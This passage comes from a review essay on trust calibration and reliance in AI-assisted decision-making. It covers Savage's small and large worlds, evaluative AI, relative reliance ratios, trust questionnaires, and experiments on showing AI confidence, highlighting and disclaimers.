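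A defender of calibration could reply that she did overtrust the tool, because it was reliable about distance and she relied on it for safety. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity covers this mistake. The reply is fair, but the distinction between distance and safety would have helped her only if she had already thought of shelter.

### Small and large worlds

Benk and Sokol explain the problem with a distinction drawn by Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed Bayesian decision theory. In that theory, a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action that is best on average. She can list every possible state of the world and every consequence of her actions in a *small world*, such as a game of roulette, but not in a *large world*. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites the two proverbs Savage used to illustrate the difference.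 People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one they can cross some bridges only when they come to them.

Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, he said this because the theory requires only that a person's judgements be consistent. To make them consistent, she would have to work out in advance how she would respond to anything she might learn. Newton, for example, could not have worked out how he would respond to the discovery that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up.

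A world can be small even if nobody knows the probabilities yet. Benk and Sokol call this *ambiguity*, and more information can remove it. For example, nobody knows the probabilities for a new scan reader until a hospital has tested it.

Savage's warning is about a theory of choice, and it doesn't automatically apply to trust. Calibration in Lee and See's sense needs only a record of outcomes. Nobody can list everything that might happen on a mountain, but a rescue service could count how often people who follow the tool get home unhurt, and a hiker whose expectation matched that rate would be calibrated. Benk and Sokol call the question of which path will not lead to a head injury ill-specified or unanswerable. Nobody can answer it with certainty beforehand, but calibration doesn't require certainty, just as it doesn't for weather forecasts. In practice, it is hard to find enough similar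 cases, since few people will have reached this fork in fog with a storm coming.

### What calibration takes for granted

Benk and Sokol's argument is stronger for decisions that are hard for reasons beyond prediction. They say calibration assumes that someone can judge whether the AI's answers are correct. The usual measures of reliance do depend on such judgments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found 13 studies that measured over-reliance, meaning agreement with incorrect advice, and 8 that measured under-reliance, meaning neglect of correct advice. Nobody can sort advice about whether to forgive a friend into correct and incorrect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) accepts that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, so it studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own in different ways.

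Calibration also presupposes a stable standard for judging advice. Unlike the length of a path, a person's goals may change when she consults an AI. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and the conversation persuades her that money matters more than living near her friends. "Take the job" is good advice by her new priorities and bad advice by her old ones. Measuring the chatbot more carefully won't settle which priorities should count. Benk and Sokol add that people often form their preferences while deciding, and that experiments avoid this problem by artificially fixing the standard.

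Finally, calibration assumes that the goals, options and possible outcomes are settled before the advice arrives, so the person only has to decide whether to trust it. Benk and Sokol cite Keren and Bruine de Bruin (2003) for the view that laying out the structure of a decision is the hard part, and that the decision is nearly trivial after that. They think many experiments turn large-world problems into small ones in order to measure them. Noti and Chen's bail experiment fits this description, because the participants only had to estimate the risk, while a judge also has to decide how much risk to the public justifies keeping someone in jail.

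### Choosing how to choose

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an AI could help with a decision.

| Level | Question | The hiker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option is best? | The left path or the right one |
| Strategy | How should I decide? | Ask the tool, phone a friend, or wait |
| Structure | What are my goals, options and criteria? | Whether shelter matters more than speed, and whether to go on at all |

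Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) call following advice *delegating*, and list it with seven other strategies. The hiker could instead follow a rule, such as always taking the fastest route in rain. She could take a small, reversible step, such as walking a few minutes down the left path and coming back if it is too exposed. She could also toss a coin. Each strategy has its own weakness. A rule, for instance, will fail in cases that its maker didn't foresee.

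With calibrated trust, the hiker can judge how well delegating is likely to work, but she also needs to know how well waiting would work. Ma and colleagues' method compares two strategies in this way, following the AI and relying on oneself. Benk and Sokol argue that there are usually more than two.

They would like AI systems to help people with strategy and structure as well as with the choice itself. People would still need to trust the system. If it listed three options for the hiker, she would have to judge whether it had left out a fourth.

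### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, a design that leaves more of the decision to the person. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what he thinks is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller polled an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. He argues that AI advisers mostly behave like Bluster, and evaluative AI is meant to behave like Prudence.

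Miller's prototype helps a doctor identify a skin lesion. Of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights the three most likely, without choosing among them. If she asks about basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, it shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller bases the design partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists (Rudolph, 2003). The best of them jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on one.

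Miller expects this to help with trust calibration because there is no recommendation to follow. The doctor must still decide whether to believe the evidence and whether the system was right to play down the other four diagnoses, but she can check some of the evidence by looking at the patient.

Tests of the design have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than recommendations did, but slightly increased under-reliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in performance.

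Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a related design on 35 medical providers, who had to decide quickly whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised the patient's information, and another added a recommendation at the end, which was right 75% of the time. Compared with no AI, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation display and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone. Neither the improvement with the summary alone nor the difference between the two displays was significant. The recommendation may not explain the whole gain, because in a third of cases providers had answered and moved on before it appeared.

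Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of error people make. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. To measure how much evidence each participant required before saying yes, they used

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes she accepts and F is the share of false ones. Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher c means she needs more evidence. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 compared with working alone, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not change c significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given only evidence took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared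 with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller estimate a baseline c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved unusually strict people closer to neutral. They call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it is one depends on how bad each error is. In a criminal investigation, a lower threshold means more false accusations and fewer missed culprits, and people can reasonably disagree about the right balance.

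The experiments by Mastrianni and colleagues and by Benk and Miller used questions with known answers, so they can't show whether giving people evidence helps when no right answer is known. In comparing designs, Miller concedes that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much the possible outcomes matter to those affected. One surgeon in the trauma study saw this as the main difficulty, saying that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data."

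### Whether a better definition would help

One reply to Benk and Sokol is that calibration only needs a more careful formal statement. Hullman and colleagues provide the parts for one by defining a decision problem in terms of its possible states, the available actions, the information a person sees, how that information relates to the states, and a rule that scores each action in each state. In one of their examples, booking a flight earns 50 cents if it is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. By this rule, a person should book whenever the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

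The scoring rule gives the question a right answer, but somebody has to choose the rule. A traveller who would miss her sister's wedding if the flight were late needs a different rule. Another example from Hullman and colleagues shows that a well-defined problem may not be the one researchers wanted to study. People see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulated result, so neither choice is better. Charging 25 cents to vote would make the problem well defined, but the right answer for anyone who understood the rules would be never to vote.

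Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that their framework did not apply to 7 of the 46 studies they examined. Those seven dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or reactions to music recommendations. They say that researchers who reject their standard should justify another with equal rigour, and that studies of what people value should be called descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the decisions of most interest, but Hullman and colleagues would let researchers study such decisions as long as they don't call people's choices bad without saying what a good one would be. Benk and Sokol suggest judging whether a person framed the problem to fit her goals and chose a suitable strategy, but they don't say how to measure either.

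Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, measure how widely a recommendation holds instead of whether it is correct. They ask a language model the same question repeatedly, then reword it, add details, and move it to related situations. If the hiker's tool changed its answer when she listed the paths in a different order, its recommendation would have no warrant. If it switched to the right path once she mentioned needing shelter, the warrant would be conditional, which would have been useful for her to know. For six of the seven models tested, people agreed significantly more with recommendations that had stronger warrant. However, a model that recommended the shortest path whatever the circumstances could get the highest rating.

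### The checkable parts of an open decision

Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general-purpose aim. Many open decisions contain well-defined parts. The hiker can't look up whether she should take the left path, but the length of each path, the tree cover and the storm's likely arrival time are matters of fact. She can match her trust in the tool to its record on each of these. Two hikers with the same facts and equally calibrated trust may still choose different paths because one minds the rain more.

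Henrique and Santos's stricter ideal is to know whether each opinion is right. In the bail data, this ideal was defined but out of reach. For the hiker's recommendation as a whole, it has no clear meaning until someone chooses the reward. Suppose she follows the advice to take the left path, which takes 40 minutes, while the sheltered right path takes 60. If the reward depends only on speed, she made the best choice and her trust calibration distance is zero. If avoiding injury counts for more and the right path would have kept her safe, the distance is positive.

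A person can partly avoid this problem by using her own standard. She might record how often she was glad, a month later, that she had followed an AI's advice, and match her trust to that frequency. The record would mislead her if the AI had changed what she was glad about. Checking each fact in the advice has a different weakness, because the facts can all be true while the advice leaves out what matters most. The hiker, for example, could have measured both paths herself and still not have thought about trees.

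## Whether trust is what people say or what they do

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. If trust is an attitude, she trusts the system and something else kept her from using it, but if trust is behaviour, she doesn't trust it. Researchers who want to know whether her trust is calibrated have to choose whether to measure her attitude or her behaviour, and the answer may depend on that choice.

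### The case for each side

Lee and See separate trust from reliance because workload, effort, risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on an agent. If a doctor follows a scan reader's advice more often at the end of a long shift, an experimenter who sees only this behaviour can't tell whether the doctor trusts it more or is just tired.

An underconfident driver can judge a system correctly and still rely on it too much, just as an overconfident doctor can judge one correctly and still ignore it. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, an outdated navigation system suggests a detour that might turn out faster or slower, while a driver who stays on the motorway will probably arrive slightly early. If she knows the detour is a gamble but takes it because she underestimates her own ability to judge the traffic, her behaviour looks like overtrust. Telling her more about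 the system's faults wouldn't help, because it wouldn't correct her view of her own ability.

Henrique and Santos use reliance to measure trust because they lack a definite measure of inner trust. They say they aim to work out how much better decisions would be with calibrated trust, not to uncover people's mental states. Records of decisions and outcomes are enough for this aim. Their approach also works when the trustor is a program, which may have no attitude to report.

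*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* also measures behaviour, using the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates a risk at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* argues for this measure over one of calibration, partly on the grounds that calibration requires people to tell when the AI is right, which they often can't do. But a weight of 0.25 doesn't show whether the person should have moved further.

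### What questionnaires measure

Most researchers who study trust in AI measure it by asking people. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications use questionnaires, and argue that studies measuring only reliance don't measure trust.

They tested the most popular questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. It has twelve statements, seven about trust (such as "the system is dependable") and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with the trust statements tended to disagree with the distrust statements, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

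Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. The researchers got an acceptable fit to the ratings only when they treated trust and distrust as separate rather than as a single scale.

If so, people with different attitudes can have similar average scores. Suppose one person finds the system impressive but also alarming, and rates all twelve statements 6 out of 7. Her average is 4.3 after reversing her ratings of the negatively worded statements. Another person has no strong view, rates everything 4, and averages 4.0. The result also complicates Lee and See's diagram, where distrust is the low end of the trust axis. However, people sometimes answer negatively worded statements differently whatever the subject, which might explain part of the split.

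### How 96 studies measured calibration

Of the 96 publications that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 16 used Jian's questionnaire. Others used different scales or a single question. Researchers most often combined ratings with behaviour. Some measured behaviour alone, and many of them argued that this measure was more objective. A few recorded brain activity or eye movements.

After measuring trust, researchers have to compare it with the system's capability. The most common method was to check whether people gave higher trust ratings to more reliable systems. Doctors who rated a 60% accurate system at 5 out of 7 and a 95% accurate one at 6 would pass this test, but it wouldn't show whether they overtrusted the worse system. Other researchers measured the correlation between trust and reliability. This is more informative, but someone whose trust changes far too much when reliability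 changes can still get a high correlation.

Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with the ideal behaviour for the task. In one, by Jensen, Khan and Albayram (2020), participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check the images themselves or leave them to an automated aid. The researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability how many images a participant should delegate, so that delegating 18 would count as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that participants might delegate more just to save themselves work, and Lee and See wanted to avoid mistaking such behaviour for trust.

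### Two ratios for switching and staying

Another common measure is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's. Benk and Sokol note that researchers have linked this measure to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are different concepts. The measure can look ideal even when a person relies on the AI badly.

User D, who trusts the AI most on the unfamiliar questions where it is weakest, is such a case. In the table, she and User B each answered the 100 questions alone and then again after seeing the AI's answers.

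| AI's answer | User's first answer | Questions | User B finally right | User D finally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 | 68 |

User D keeps the 60 answers on which she and the AI agreed. In the other 40 cases, she switches to the AI's answer 20 times, which is right 8 times and wrong 12 times, so her final answers match the AI's on 80 questions. Since the AI is right on 80 questions, a researcher who counted only agreement would conclude that she relies on it exactly as much as she should.

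Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios that expose the problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

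User D's relative AI reliance is 33% (8/24), and her relative self-reliance is 25% (4/16). User B agrees with the AI equally often, but her ratios are 67% (16/24) and 75% (12/16).

Neither ratio means much without the other. User A, who always follows the AI, has a perfect relative AI reliance of 100% but a relative self-reliance of 0%. Someone who followed it in a random half of the disagreements would average 50% on each. The two ratios add up to about 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, however often they follow it. User B's ratios add up to 142%, while User D's add up to only 58%, which is less than User D would average by choosing at random.

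Researchers should report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, because a single overall score can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in most disagreements, people can raise such a score just by following it more often.

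The ratios also have limits. They measure outcomes, so User B scores below 100% on both even though she makes the best use of what she knows. To calculate them, researchers also need each person's answer from before she saw the advice. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a procedure with separate steps, but people at work may see the advice first. The ratios also don't show why User D switched when she did.

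### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Reliance doesn't always follow trust closely, so it matters which one researchers measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Errors in either measure could account for some of the rest, so the figure doesn't show how much the attitude itself matters.

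*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and concludes that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall to match. The evidence is thin, because only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors and measured what they did next. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected stated trust in the AI more than actual reliance on it. Fike and colleagues found no formal analysis of calibration in any of the six.

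It is also unclear how much a person's reliance should fall when her stated trust falls. A drop of one point on a seven-point scale has no obvious equivalent in the number of answers she follows. Even if she states her trust as the probability that an answer is right, her behaviour should change only when that probability crosses her own chance of being right. A user who is right 75% of the time alone should still follow every answer if her trust falls from 0.95 to 0.80, but none if it falls from 0.76 to 0.74. Continued reliance after an error is therefore not enough to show overtrust.

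### A running score that mixes the two

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to avoid choosing between ratings and behaviour by combining them into one score. They built a chatbot that tracks a user's trust during a conversation and compares it with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people each used it for one session on hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps in total.

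After each response, the participant accepted or rejected it and rated her self-confidence, the importance of the task, and how reliable and predictable the result was. CRiDiT turned these into a trust score between 0 and 1. The initial weights were 0.7 for behaviour and 0.3 for ratings, but the program squared and rescaled them to add up to 1, so the effective weights were 0.845 and 0.155.

A hidden observer scored the machine by recording good and bad events, including flaws the researchers had planted, and judging how serious they were. CRiDiT subtracted this score from the person's. It counted as overtrust if the person's score was higher by more than a threshold, which was 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task, and as undertrust if it was lower by more than that threshold.

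The weights are choices, and they can change the verdict. Suppose a participant accepts a response, which counts as 1, but her ratings come to only 0.4, and the machine's score is 0.80. CRiDiT's own formula also allows for uncertainty, but a simple weighted average shows the effect:

| Weight on behaviour | Weight on ratings | Trust score | Difference | Verdict at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.91 | +0.11 | Overtrust |
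| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.82 | +0.02 | Calibrated |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Undertrust |

The combined score also hides the mismatch between what she said and what she did, and that mismatch may be the most useful thing to know about her. Ding and colleagues leave open whether giving behaviour more weight works better than weighting the two equally.

The starting scores were also choices. The machine's score began every session at 0.925, which was the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. The participants' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658, so CRiDiT classed all 15 as undertrusting before they saw any responses. A participant needed to average more than 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire to count as calibrated. Some items were also scored in the wrong direction, so greater concern about privacy raised the trust score.

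Timing also caused errors. In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the machine's score to 0.492 while the participant's stayed at 0.876, and CRiDiT recorded severe overtrust before she had rated the flawed response. After she rated it, her score fell to 0.650. Ding and colleagues present the sessions as a test of the software, not of its users. They acknowledge that nobody has validated its formulas or shown that the two scores are comparable. They conclude that a future version should compare the evidence behind the scores, not just the scores.

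### A test on the same cases

Researchers can test whether reliance is a good substitute for the attitude of trust, though experiments can't settle what the word "trust" should mean. They would have to measure what people expect, what they do and whether the AI is right, all on the same cases. A participant would answer a yes-or-no question, see the AI's answer, state the probability that it is right, and then give her final answer.

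When she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should switch whenever she thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be right. If people nearly always do this, Henrique and Santos lose little by using reliance, at least for telling which answer a person thinks is more likely to be right. If people often give the AI a 70% chance of being right and keep their own answer anyway, something besides their expectation guides them, as Lee and See hold. Researchers could look for the cause by adding time pressure or extra work and checking whether reliance changes while the stated probabilities stay the same.

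The stated probabilities would also show what kind of help a person needs. User D may be wrong about where the AI is strong, or she may know where it is strong and fail to act on it, and her switches alone don't show which. Better information about the AI would help only if she is wrong about its strengths. But people who have just stated a probability may feel bound to act on it, so some participants would have to make the same decisions without being asked for one.

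## How well people tell good AI advice from bad

One way to help people decide when to follow an AI is to show them its confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a test of this in which 72 people used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, answering each one alone before the AI helped. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, given as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

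Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often participants chose the AI's prediction. Without the AI's confidence figures, participants chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the figures, they chose it significantly more often when confidence was above 80%. The same was true of participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Showing confidence therefore improved calibration, but it did not make the final answers significantly more accurate.

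### Why better calibration may not improve decisions

Participants working alone were right on 65% of the cases. The AI was right on 75%, and it was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. When the AI was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, so their own answers were no better than the AI's. When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few chances to improve by switching to its answer.

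An invented example shows how little there was to win. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is confident about 60 of them.

| | AI confident | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 40 |
| AI right | 54 | 24 |
| Person right alone | 48 | 22 |
| Person and AI disagree | 10 | 20 |
| AI right when they disagree | 8 | 11 |

If the person follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements, she gets 74 questions right on average. Suppose she can instead see the AI's confidence, and follows it in 8 of the 10 disagreements where it is confident and 6 of the 20 where it is unsure. Her behaviour is much better matched to the AI's capability, but her average rises only to 75.4. She gains 1.8 correct answers where the AI is confident and loses 0.4 where it is unsure, because it is slightly better than she is even then. She would get 78 right by copying all of the AI's answers.

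An experiment with 36 people per group and 40 cases per person would probably not detect a gain of 1.4 points, because chance alone often produces a difference that large. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a small benefit.

User B gained from calibration because she relied on herself for unfamiliar questions and was better than the AI at them. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants a similar advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI. But the AI's accuracy in advance tests fell only from 84% to 83%, so these participants had little to add. Ma and colleagues later got better results on a similar task with an interface that also accounted for the person's own chance of being right.

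### What users think a language model knows

Chatbots rarely show a confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

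The researchers also worked out each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

They measured discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

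| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These figures are for the models' ordinary explanations. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although each model had information that would have let users do much better.

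People were also poorly calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between the probability they gave that an answer was right and the share of answers that were right was about 0.29, mostly because they expected too many right answers. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

Correcting the overall level of trust would not have closed the gap in discrimination. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions. A user who gave every answer a 55% chance of being right would have been well calibrated, like User A, but would have had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

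In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, regardless of their actual confidence, and gave explanations of varying length. People trusted the unsure answers less. They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]".

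Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two had happened to match, such as those where the model's confidence was low and its explanation used uncertain wording. Calibration and discrimination were both better in these judgements than with the ordinary explanations. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

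Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones again did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' answers. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find the right answer even when they rightly doubted the model's.

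How well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also limits how much honest wording could help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published figures on factual questions and finds that most AUCs fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could lower its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it was least sure of, but it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers too. Out of 100 answers, the user would get at most 37 right ones and about 2 wrong ones.

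### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

Another approach is to make people more careful with advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers picked the advice so that it was right half the time on the logic questions.

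One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. The others saw one of these versions:

- The *disclaimer* version ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- The *highlighting* version marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The *implicit answer* version argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out.

The table shows how people responded when the advice on a logic question differed from their first answer.

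| Version | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 121% |

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would have a sum of about 100%, as with the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The group with plain advice was not far above that. Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more right advice too, so it mainly made them rely less on the advice.

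Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' combined measure, which divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was good or bad. The result may be a fluke, since it had a p-value of 0.04 and was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons on that measure, nine of which came from the jars.

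The highlighting may have failed because it marked words to which the language model gave a low probability, and such words can appear in true sentences. A word gets a low probability when other words would also have fitted, and a false statement can consist entirely of words with a high probability. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen which words to colour. They also rated advice with this highlighting as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

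Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the four groups. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. Participants would have reached 50% by always copying the advice, and 62% by always choosing the better of their own answer and the advice. The measures of reliance can improve without accuracy improving, because Bo and colleagues count rejecting wrong advice as a success even when the participant's own answer was also wrong. Most first answers were wrong, so this must have happened often.

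The jars gave similar results. Estimates were off by 46% on average before the advice and 47% after it, while the better of the two estimates was off by 29%. None of the three versions significantly improved the combined measure.

On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. A user who checks only the answers she feels unsure about would therefore miss many of these errors.

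### When the AI's confidence is misleading

Showing an AI's confidence helps only if the figure is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each experiment had 126 participants, 42 per group.

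In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. In the second, they learned at the start of practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, found out after each photo whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the problem, no support | Recognised the problem, with support | Gain in accuracy, no support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
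|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The gains measure how much the AI's advice improved people's answers on 30 further photos. Misleading confidence cut the gain by about 40%. All three AIs were equally good, but without support, people adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the accurately confident AI's 57% of the time, and the underconfident AI's 40% of the time.

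Few people recognised the problem without support, which is unsurprising. They had seen ten answers and didn't know which were right, so they had almost nothing to compare with the AI's confidence. The higher figures with support are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had told these participants what was wrong. Even then, about a quarter gave the wrong answer when asked.

Telling participants that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated didn't help much. Those who learned that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their gain from the advice did not improve significantly. Their trust in the accuracy of its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a rating scale, though the accuracy was the same. Trust also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, among participants who learned that the AI was underconfident, although they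 should have trusted each answer more than the AI's stated confidence suggested.

The wording of the message may have caused part of the fall. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one. Someone who took 20 points off a claim of 80% would expect the answer to be right 60% of the time, which is below the 65% that people managed alone, and would sensibly ignore it. However, this can't explain the fall for the underconfident AI, because its message gave a similar example in the other direction. People seem to have taken inaccurate confidence figures as a sign that the AI itself was poor.

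Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people to receive support, which weakens the comparison. They also gave all the forms of support together. It would be useful to know whether people do better with a simple correction, such as a display that already subtracts the extra 10 points.

### Explanations and disclosed limits

An explanation might help a user see that an answer is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their income task by showing how much each fact about a person had pushed the AI's prediction up or down. They hoped that when the AI was unsure, people would see facts pushing in both directions and become cautious. Instead, people chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of its confidence, as if they had seen no explanation. But only nine people saw the explanations, so the experiment could have detected only a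 large effect.

Later studies, including Bansal's, have not been much more encouraging. In a study of medical practitioners, Naiseh and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation and saw signs of over-reliance.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether it helps to tell people about a system's limits. In it, 418 people in the UK saw how an AI had judged 15 photos of skin lesions. Each photo came with a score for how likely melanoma was, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The reliability score was low when the photo was unlike those the AI had learned from. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

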